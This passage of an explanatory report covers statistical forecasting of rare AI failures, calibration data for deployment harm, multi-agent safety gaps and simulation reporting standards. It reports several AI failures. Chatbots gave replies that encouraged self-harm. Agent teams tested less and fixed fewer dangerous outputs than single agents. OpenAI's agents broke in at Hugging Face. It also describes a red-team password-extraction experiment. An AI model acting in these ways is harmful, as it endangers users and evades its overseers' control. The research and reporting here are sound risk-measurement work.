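The test used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings, the rest served as the deployment, and the forecasts matched the deployment results well. But the split was random, so nearly every request had versions on both sides, and the deployment contained new wordings but hardly any new subjects. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest test score. To extrapolate past that score, a developer could feed these estimates into the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues.

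### Models that outsiders can only query

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal values and word probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(severe | last level)

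Each level is a threshold of severity, and each factor is the chance that an answer that reaches one threshold also reaches the next. In the study, severity was mainly the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), because a model that gets stuck and keeps writing wastes computing power. A severe answer had at least 20,000 tokens.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the procedure began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens, so 878 became the first threshold. The program then made small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, rejecting any change that brought the length below 878, until it had 1,000 prompts above the threshold. The longest tenth of the new answers set the next threshold at 1,719 tokens, and another round raised it to 8,118. Of the prompts above that last threshold, 33.5 percent produced answers of at least 20,000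 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The procedure used 3,700 prompts in total. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer on average.

For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 percent, about 40 times Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Part of the difference may come from a safety filter, which blocked 73 percent of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting only the prompts that passed the filter would raise its rate to about 0.12 percent, still about a tenth of GPT-5.4's. The two models also ran at different settings for how long they reason. The method assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which was true of the ten open-weight models in the study but not of these two.

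In four settings with open-weight models, the average of five runs fell inside the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues therefore claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

The larger problem is that the probabilities apply only to prompts generated by the program. It makes each prompt by using a second language model to turn 200 random numbers into 40 tokens, so the prompts do not resemble a sample of what users write. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the chance of an overlong answer was 54.5 percent with one such model and 0.9 percent with another. Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how common these failures are in real use. The results can support a comparison between models, since every model can be tested on the same distribution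 of prompts, but not a claim about how often a deployed system fails.

The method also relies on severity increasing gradually. For example, an answer of 8,000 tokens is a useful step towards one of 20,000. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, prompts without it may not show which change would bring the failure closer, and in that case the levels would not help reach it.

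### Three ways the straight line can fail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method of Jones and colleagues on WildChat prompts that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic. They measured the risk that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example with a small model, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose this example because its error was large, but the extrapolation covered less than one order of magnitude, while a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six.

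They divide the error into three parts: noise, curvature, and a kind of input missing from the test.

The noise comes from fitting only a few high scores. It affects the forecast even if the true tail is perfectly straight, and on average it makes the forecast too high. The standard procedure plots each top score as though it were slightly less rare than it usually is, so the line rises too steeply. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger still. By the same formula, a forecast from 1,000 inputs to a billion would on average be right for 86 billion. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues' overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. A small correction to the procedure removes this bias, and an ordinary interval can show the remaining scatter. The size of that scatter depends only on the numbers of inputs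 and the steepness of the tail, so a developer can simulate it and publish the range.

Curvature is harder to deal with because the top scores contain little information about it. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in inputs added 0.5 to the score. Suppose each increase instead adds 10 percent less, or 10 percent more, than the one before:

| What each tenfold increase adds | Failure probability of the worst input in 10,000 | In a billion |
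|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 5.7% | 58% |
| The same amount | 6.6% | 80% |
| 10% more than the last | 7.5% | 94% |

These three cases would look almost the same even in a test with 10,000 inputs, but they lead to very different forecasts for a billion. The developer can include this uncertainty in an interval by fitting several tail shapes and reporting the full range of forecasts. A simple check is to refit the line to the top 50 scores instead of the top ten and see whether the forecast changes. However, as with structural uncertainty in an agent-based model, the interval covers only the shapes the developer thought to include.

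An interval calculated from test scores cannot show the effect of a kind of input missing from the test. Suppose a very safe model's test scores lead to a forecast that the worst input in a billion will cause a failure 0.005 percent of the time, but one input in a million is of an unusual kind that causes a failure half the time. A test with 1,000 inputs has a 99.9 percent chance of containing none of these, while a billion conversations contain about 1,000 of them and lead to about 500 failures. If the developer repeated the test with other inputs, the forecasts would nearly always agree, so the interval would be narrow and wrong. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, fitting a more flexible curve or using more of the top scores does not remove this error, because the scores of common inputs may contain no information about the rare kind.

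The 3/n rule still limits how common a missing kind of input can be. If a kind of input is absent from 1,000 independent test inputs, it probably makes up less than 0.3 percent of the inputs that the test represents. A billion conversations could still include up to 3 million of them, and the rule puts no limit on how badly each one might turn out.

A change in users after release can cause the same error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the test and deployment inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures while their extremes are arbitrarily far apart. Their proof adds about two very risky inputs to every N in deployment. When N is a billion, this hardly changes the overall mix but determines the worst input in a billion. So even if a developer shows that test conversations closely resemble real ones on average, their tails may still differ.

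### Training a model to have a predictable tail

A better forecasting method cannot remove the third error, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

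A model can become less safe as its failures become easier to predict. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. Training without safeguards, on a single fixed split, cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of revealing the password from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

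With that safeguard, training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making the errors about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, where a program had to find its way through a grid with traps, the new method did no better than ordinary training on its own, with factors of 14 and 15. It did twice as well when the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically.

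A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2, so a typical error shrank by a little less than half. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 groups of prompts kept out of training.

The password scores covered only the first token of each reply, so a model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. The trained model never revealed it.

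These results are encouraging, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones, and most of the tasks were artificial. The training also included the rare, risky kinds of input that the small tests usually lacked. In the password game, these were prompts that the researchers had optimised to extract the password, and they made up 0.32 percent of the total. A developer who can collect such inputs can also test the model on them directly. The training provides no evidence that the forecast will hold for kinds of input that nobody has collected.

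## Which calibration data exist for AI deployments and which are missing

A developer who knew a model's failure rate exactly, including its rarest failures, would still not know how much harm the model causes. That also depends on how many people use it and for what, whether anything catches the failures, and what the uncaught ones lead to. A simulation of a deployment needs a value for each of these, so it helps to write expected harm as a chain:

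expected harm = G × N × Σ (w × f × u × h)

N is the number of uses, and the sum runs over kinds of situation. For each kind, w is its share of all uses, f is the failure rate, u is the share of failures that go uncaught, and h is the average harm per uncaught failure. G is the factor by which interactions between AI systems raise or lower the total.

To see why each situation needs its own values, suppose 99 percent of conversations are ordinary and 1 percent are with people in a crisis. The model fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations and 100 of every 100,000 crisis conversations, so its overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. Nothing catches the failures, and they cause harm 0.1 percent of the time in ordinary conversations and 10 percent of the time in a crisis. The result is about 0.1 harms per 100,000 conversations. Multiplying the overall failure rate by the average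 of h over all conversations gives only 0.004, which is about 25 times too low, because half the failures happen in the 1 percent of conversations where a failure is most likely to cause harm.

Very little of this chain is public:

| Link | Public | Held by companies | No known measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Occasional totals | Complete logs of their own products | A total across companies in one unit |
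| Mix of situations | Shares by topic, country and age group | Conversations they could sort by risk | What users do with the answers |
| Failure rate | A few categories from a few companies | Rates from private conversations | Failures that no grader recognises |
| Share not caught | Almost nothing | Records of blocked replies | Failures that pass every check |
| Harm per uncaught failure | Individual cases in the news and in court | Complaints from users | What happened to most of the people affected |
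| Interaction | Laboratory experiments | Logs of their own agents | Encounters between different companies' agents |

### Uses and situations

By mid-2025, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, who sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI now publishes usage data up to the third quarter of 2026, including a ranking of countries by messages per person and the share of messages from each age group.

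These figures help show who uses ChatGPT, but they don't sort uses by risk. For example, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that 7.8 percent of messages are about multimedia. That category could include both birthday cards and fake intimate pictures of a classmate, which would have to be counted separately in a safety estimate.

Even with a complete log, someone must decide what counts as one use. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three options for a hospital: every output of the AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, or every patient visit during which it is running. If ten patients come to harm in a month with 100,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 visits, the rate is 1 in 10,000 outputs, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 100 visits, and a developer could truthfully report whichever is lowest.

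*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses public figures to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The paper applies this share to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, then multiplies the result by the share of replies classed as undesirable in OpenAI's tests, which it puts at about 60 percent until July 2025 and 8 percent by the end of that year.

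| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful replies rose by two thirds while the rate fell by nearly half, so chatbots could be getting safer and still doing more harm. These percentage changes are more trustworthy than the figures for either year. OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations, so applying their results to all conversations about self-harm probably overstates the failure rate. If it overstates the rate by the same factor in both years, the percentage changes are still correct.

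The estimate stops at the chatbot's reply because no public source shows what happened to the users afterwards. In a database of news reports, the researchers found one case of suicide for 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025. They counted these as four harms, which is one for every million of the 4 million harmful replies. If the chatbots did contribute to those cases, this is a rough minimum for the rate at which harmful replies lead to harm, and the true rate could be far higher.

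### Incident counts without a denominator

Databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. It is tempting to use such numbers to calibrate a simulation's harms, but a count mixes three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

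The 55 percent rise could therefore come from 55 percent more use, with no change in how dangerous each use is. It could also come from journalists paying more attention.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the AI Incident Database's news-based counts follow a more complete record. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. There were up to 22 of these reports a month, while the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

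Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because newspapers cover fatal crashes but not minor ones. A news-based count might still be a reasonable record of the worst crashes, but a modeller who calibrated a simulation's monthly collisions to it would be fitting mostly noise.

Dividing a count by exposure can change the apparent trend, but it requires exposure data. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues used miles driven. The raw count was flat, while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though not significantly (p = 0.27). They had no equivalent figure for deepfakes, so they used the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a software site, and assumed that each star lost half its weight in two years. They acknowledge that the result describes patterns of reporting, not risk per use.

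Severity is also hard to determine from these databases. The severity ratings MIT publishes come from a language model that reads the submitted reports. If a report leaves out how badly someone was hurt, a better model will not recover that information.

### What EU law requires companies to disclose

The EU's AI Act should eventually produce more reports of harm. Its Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. But the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. There will probably be few Article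 73 reports before then.

Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent companies its first formal questions three weeks later.

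It is not yet clear how much data this reporting duty will produce. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which first reported this, adds that the Act is vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

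Even complete reporting would supply only part of the data needed for calibration. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Santoro adds that no current reporting effort has solved the problem of the missing denominator.

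EU law gives researchers more access to data about platforms than to data about chatbots. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Someone calibrating the imagined video platform against a real one could request viewing logs. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right to a chatbot's conversations, so they rely on chats shared by volunteers, such as those in WildChat.

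### Driverless cars and a known exposure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
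| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash data are far better evidence than exists for any chatbot. The unit of exposure is obvious, the law requires Waymo to report crashes, and police records provide a human baseline. Waymo adjusts this baseline for where in each city its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

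Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The reduction also varies from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, so the overall figure is a poor forecast for a new city.

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted only crashes serious enough for a police report and found that Waymo's rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. This kind of evidence is fragile because it depends on access to mileage data. The researchers also had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and other companies, but could not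 calculate their rates because only Waymo's mileage was available.

Even 271 million miles are too few for some outcomes. The 95 percent reduction in the worst crashes comes from about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could plausibly be from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo reports no comparison for deaths alone because it has not driven far enough. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over Waymo's mileage. An equally dangerous fleet would have none 7 percent of the time, so even a record of no fatal crashes would fall just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

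The figures also cover only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow. A car that stops unexpectedly and blocks an ambulance isn't counted unless somebody hits it. The mileage also pools many versions of the software. If a new version had twice the injury rate of its predecessors, it would have about seven injury crashes in 5 million miles instead of the expected three or four, but a version with an unchanged rate would have seven or more about 5 percent of the time. Waymo uses separate tests, not this comparison, to decide whether a new version is ready.

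### When AI systems work together

Most published failure rates describe one model working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of copies of the same model behaves as safely as a single copy. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 to reach 95 percent. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

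A single agent did the whole job in one version. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, who could not message each other. The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five Claude models. They also set a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The table shows how much lower the teams' average safety scores were, in percentage points:

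| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

A loss of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The model with the largest gap on one task had the smallest gap on the other, so a developer can't measure G once and apply it everywhere.

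Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, detected fewer dangerous results, and were less likely to fix the ones they detected. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the gap by 84 percent. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The explanation was less well supported for the recommender.

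Reorganising the team of agents helped more than adding reviewers or a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. A simulation of a deployment therefore has to include how the agents divide their work, which companies rarely publish.

Agents that serve different people have other problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. They compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

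| Setting and measure | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release: value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Across four models, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Testing each agent alone would not reveal that a message arrives too late.

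The size of the gap again depended on details. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the clinic's success rate fell from 92.6 to 56.9 percent when callers gave the facts over several calls, but only from 96.8 to 92.8 percent when they gave them all at once. Giving the Opus 5 team a set of rules about booking urgent patients reversed the result, raising its success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent.

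Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios to create conflict, and most of their outcomes are lost work or ignored requests rather than injuries. The results are good evidence that single-agent rates don't carry over to groups, but they don't estimate G for real deployments. To estimate it, somebody would have to record how often deployed agents meet and what they compete for.

Knowing how often each agent makes each choice would not be enough either, because group results also depend on whether the agents' choices are correlated. Suppose ten agents each send a job to one of two servers, and each server can handle five jobs. If every agent tosses its own coin to choose, an average of 8.8 jobs get done. If all ten use the same coin, they all pick the same server and only five get done. In both cases, each agent picks each server half the time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources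 despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups of nine agents. For two models, the choice rates were nearly the same whether the agents in a group received the same number or different ones, but the group results differed markedly.

### One missing input

Suppose a developer expects a billion conversations and has measured a failure rate of 2 in 100,000, so there will be 20,000 failures. Nobody knows what share of them will cause harm, but everyone agrees that it lies between 0.0001 and 0.1. The number of harms is therefore between 2 and 2,000.

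To get a single forecast, the developer might draw the share at random from this range. A uniform distribution makes every value equally likely. A log-uniform distribution makes every order of magnitude equally likely, so that a share between 0.0001 and 0.001 is as probable as one between 0.01 and 0.1. Both are common ways to express ignorance, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| | Uniform | Log-uniform |
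|---|---|---|
| Mean number of harms | 1,001 | 289 |
| Median number of harms | 1,001 | 63 |
| Probability of fewer than 100 harms | 5% | 57% |
| Probability of more than 1,000 harms | 50% | 10% |

These columns differ because of a line of code that few readers would notice, not because of any data. Depending on that line, a developer who promised fewer than 100 harms could report that the promise is more likely than not to hold or that it is almost certain to fail.

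The developer would do better here to report the range of 2 to 2,000 harms and work out what it implies for the claim. A promise of fewer than 5,000 harms holds anywhere in the range, so the developer doesn't need a distribution to support it. A promise of fewer than 100 holds only if less than 0.5 percent of failures cause harm. The developer can publish this condition so that readers who know something about the failures can judge whether it is realistic.

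Scenarios are useful when the unknown share depends on how people will use the system. If users check every answer, the share might be 0.0001, which gives 2 harms. If some users act on answers without checking, it might be 0.003, which gives 60. If a program carries out the answers automatically, it might be 0.1, which gives 2,000. The developer could then promise fewer than 100 harms for the first two uses and forbid the third. Averaging the scenarios would hide how much the number of harms depends on whether the third use is allowed.

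A probability distribution makes more sense when there is evidence about its shape, for instance from several earlier releases. It can also make sense when somebody, such as an insurer setting a premium, has to act on a single number. In that case, expert estimates are usually better than a default distribution. A psychiatrist who has read hundreds of failed conversations may have good reason to think a share of 10 percent is absurd, and neither column of the table includes that knowledge.

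Abraham and colleagues also favour expert panels, because their statistical model could not recover the pattern of California's collisions from news reports. They showed that someone who knows the industry can pick out important changes from the same reports, such as the arrival and withdrawal of Cruise's cars. But they had already analysed the official collision data, so the test was not blind.

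Experts can also be confidently wrong about something nobody has measured. Mengesha and colleagues rank expert estimates below direct measurements and below estimates pieced together from partial data. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts can't agree. The range for the share in this example spans three orders of magnitude. If one expert's estimate implies 10 harms and another's implies 1,000, publishing both is more informative than publishing an average of 505 that neither believes.

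Even a rough measurement of the share of failures that lead to harm would help more than any of these methods. Suppose the developer picks 300 failures at random, follows up with the users, and finds no harm. By the 3/n rule, the share is then below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, which lowers the upper limit from 2,000 harms to 200. This would narrow the forecast more than another billion simulated conversations. The follow-up would require the users' consent and some uncomfortable phone calls, and it would miss harms that appear later or that people don't want to discuss.

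## What reporting standards for simulations require, and how often authors comply

A developer who doesn't know what share of failures cause harm can publish the whole range of 2 to 2,000 harms or pick one convenient number from it. Fields with a longer history of simulation have standards for what authors should publish. Most items in these standards concern how the model works, and few concern how uncertain its results are.

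### ODD and the description of a model

ODD, which stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details, is a standard format for describing agent-based models. Ecologists introduced it in 2006 and revised it in 2010 and 2020. Early descriptions of such models were often too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model from them, as Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*. The format has seven elements, shown here with what each might contain for the imagined video platform:

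| Element | Video platform |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question the model should answer, and the real patterns it should reproduce, such as an average of 12 views per user per day |
| Entities, state variables and scales | 10,000 users with their interests, 1,000 videos with their views so far, 90 days |
| Process overview and scheduling | A user opens the app, sees ten videos and watches some, and the view counts change |
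| Design concepts | Eleven topics, including which results emerge from the rules and which steps use random numbers |
| Initialization | The number of views each video has on the first day |
| Input data | Outside events during the run, such as school holidays |
| Submodels | The full ranking formula, with the value of b |

*ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020) includes a few instructions about uncertainty. It recommends that parameter tables include the range of values analysed and their sources. Authors should also say which processes use random numbers and why, but they don't have to report how much the results vary between runs.

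Another instruction is to state whether the analysis considered only averages or also differences among agents. A distribution across agents is easy to confuse with an outcome distribution. On the video platform, the distribution across agents would show how many harmful videos each user saw in one run, not how total exposure differs between runs.

The guidance mentions one result about a rare or extreme outcome, the number of runs out of 1,000 in which a simulated population dies out within 100 years. It gives this only as an example of a model output, so an author who reported the average population size instead would also comply.

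ODD leaves out simulation experiments on purpose. Grimm and colleagues considered adding a protocol for them but decided it could be as complex as ODD itself, and that describing a model is a separate task from describing how people use it. A company could therefore describe the video platform well enough for a stranger to rebuild it without mentioning the runs at 70 and 95.

### Documenting tests and analysis

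An optional template, *Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020), covers some of what ODD leaves out. Authors who follow it describe how they calibrated the model, compared it with other data and analysed its sensitivity, and what experiments they ran. They state the input ranges they tested and the number of runs at each setting, but they don't have to justify that number.

The template's own examples show that a reader may learn little from this. In one, researchers studying geese tested seven values of one input, ten of another and six of a third, and ran each of the 420 combinations ten times. The passage does not explain why they chose ten runs. In another, researchers ran a model of seals ten times at each setting and averaged the results before comparing them with tracking data, so the comparison left out the variation between runs.

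TRACE is a broader format that covers a model's whole development. The name is short for "transparent and comprehensive model evaludation", where the last word combines "evaluation" and "validation". Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, list its eight elements:

- **Problem formulation:** the decision the model should inform, and how far readers may extrapolate from it
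- **Model description:** preferably in the ODD format
- **Data evaluation:** the quality and sources of the data
- **Conceptual model evaluation:** the simplifying assumptions and the reasons for them
- **Implementation verification:** tests for programming errors
- **Model output verification:** how well the output matches observations, and how much calibration that took
- **Model analysis:** how sensitive the output is to the parameters, and how well the modellers understand what produces it
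- **Model output corroboration:** comparisons with data that the modellers did not use, and preferably did not know about, while building the model

Output verification and corroboration are separate because a good fit can be misleading. Schulze and colleagues mention a model that matched the data impressively, but almost entirely because of a series of numbers the modeller had fed into it. By contrast, a model of beech forests predicted where very old trees would stand. Its developers had not considered this when they built it, and historical data later confirmed the prediction.

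Unlike ODD, TRACE includes sensitivity analysis in the documentation. But none of its eight elements specifically covers the number of runs, the outcome distribution or its tail.

### Two checklists from other kinds of simulation

*Strengthening the Reporting of Empirical Simulation Studies* (Monks et al., 2019) presents STRESS, a set of 20-item checklists. There is one each for agent-based models, simulations of queues, and simulations of stocks and flows. The items cover the study's objectives, the model's logic, data, experiments, software and access to the code. They include the number of runs and the method for calculating any confidence intervals. Grimm and colleagues (2020) knew of no one who had used such a checklist for an agent-based model.

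Morris, White and Crowther (2019) set out ADEMP in *Using Simulation Studies to Evaluate Statistical Methods*. It is for studies in which statisticians test a method on artificial data whose true answer they know. The letters stand for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities the method should estimate), methods and performance measures. Authors should justify their number of runs and report the simulation error, the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of runs.

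For a share p of n independent runs, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

The video platform's exceedance probability of 10 percent comes from 20 runs, so its standard error is 6.7 percentage points. Reducing that error to one percentage point would take about 900 runs (0.1 × 0.9/0.01²). A modeller could use this calculation to justify the number of runs in advance.

This table compares what the standards require or recommend:

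| | ODD | Optional template | TRACE | STRESS | ADEMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input ranges | In parameter tables | Yes | Not specifically | For inputs varied in experiments | Yes |
| Sensitivity analysis | No | Yes | Yes | No separate item | No separate item |
| Number of runs | No | Yes, without a reason | Not specifically | Yes, without a reason | Yes, with a reason |
| Simulation error | No | No | No | How authors calculated any intervals | Yes |
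| Full outcome distribution | No | No | No | No | Suggested as a check |
| Tail quantiles | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the five standards requires tail results. An author could follow all five and still report only averages with their standard errors. For the video platform, those would be a mean of 18 and a standard error of about 5, which would not show that one run in twenty reached 95.

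### What published studies contain

Schulze and colleagues examined 29 publications, found in a search covering 2000 to 2016, that presented agent-based models of people and their natural environment. Thirteen (45 percent) included little or no analysis of the model, or only compared scenarios. Seven (24 percent) included some sensitivity analysis, but none did it systematically. Eight (28 percent) went further in some respects, such as varying many inputs together or running deliberately unrealistic scenarios.

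Only eleven publications (38 percent) mentioned comparing the model's output with data, and just one tested it against data that the modellers had not used to build it. Schulze and colleagues suspect that many modellers do check whether a model is realistic enough but don't write down their criteria. If so, these counts understate how much checking takes place, but readers still can't use unreported checks to decide whether to trust a result.

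Lack of resources is another reason for omitting analysis. One team in the sample admitted that it had spent all its resources on a complex model and could not explore other ways of representing the agents. A simpler model that left money for analysis might have been more useful.

Reviews of other subjects describe similar problems. *State of the Art in Agent-Based Modeling of Urban Crime* covers 45 publications. Most lacked the detail needed to repeat the work, and few used real data to calibrate parameters. Borgonovo and colleagues found that agent-based modeling studies often omit sensitivity analysis or include only a partial, improvised version.

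The largest of these surveys covers mathematical models in general. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas. They recorded whether the authors had varied inputs together or one at a time, both when estimating how uncertain the output was and when finding which inputs mattered:

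| | Finding which inputs matter | Estimating the output's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs varied together | 41% | 21% |
| One input at a time | 34% | 7% |
| Unclear or absent | 25% | 72% |

The search targeted sensitivity analysis, so the 72 percent is not an estimate for all modelling papers. But every paper it returned also had the word "uncertainty" in its title, abstract or keywords, so one might have expected more of them to report how uncertain their results were.

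Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, but only 7 percent of the papers clearly used one. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. A modeller who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time stays inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube and never tests the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs its equivalent fills only 0.25 percent of the space. For the 19 inputs in the CovidSim study, the share would be about 1 in 11 million.

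Saltelli and colleagues judge that 42 percent of the papers failed to explore the inputs properly. The figure could range from just over 20 percent to 65 percent, depending on how they treat models that may or may not be linear. They argue that ordinary papers are probably worse than the highly cited ones in their sample. That is plausible, but selecting highly cited papers also favours older ones, so the sample may miss recent improvements.

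Neither Schulze and colleagues nor Saltelli and colleagues counted how many authors justified their number of runs. This is unfortunate because authors can easily choose the number by habit, and the 50 or 100 runs common in exploratory studies were far too few for the precision that Blando and colleagues wanted.

Even a careful study can leave out one source of spread. Magliocca, McConnell and Walls (2018), in *Integrating Global Sensitivity Approaches to Deconstruct Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities*, simulated housing development on a coast at risk from storms. They fully described the model using an extended version of ODD and varied seven inputs together. Because variance can be misleading when outcomes are skewed, they also used a method that compares whole distributions and can focus on rare, severe outcomes. But they fixed the random seed, which held the model's other random elements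 constant, including home buyers' incomes. Their results therefore show how the inputs affect development, but not how much development would vary with a different draw of buyers.

### Whether standards change what authors report

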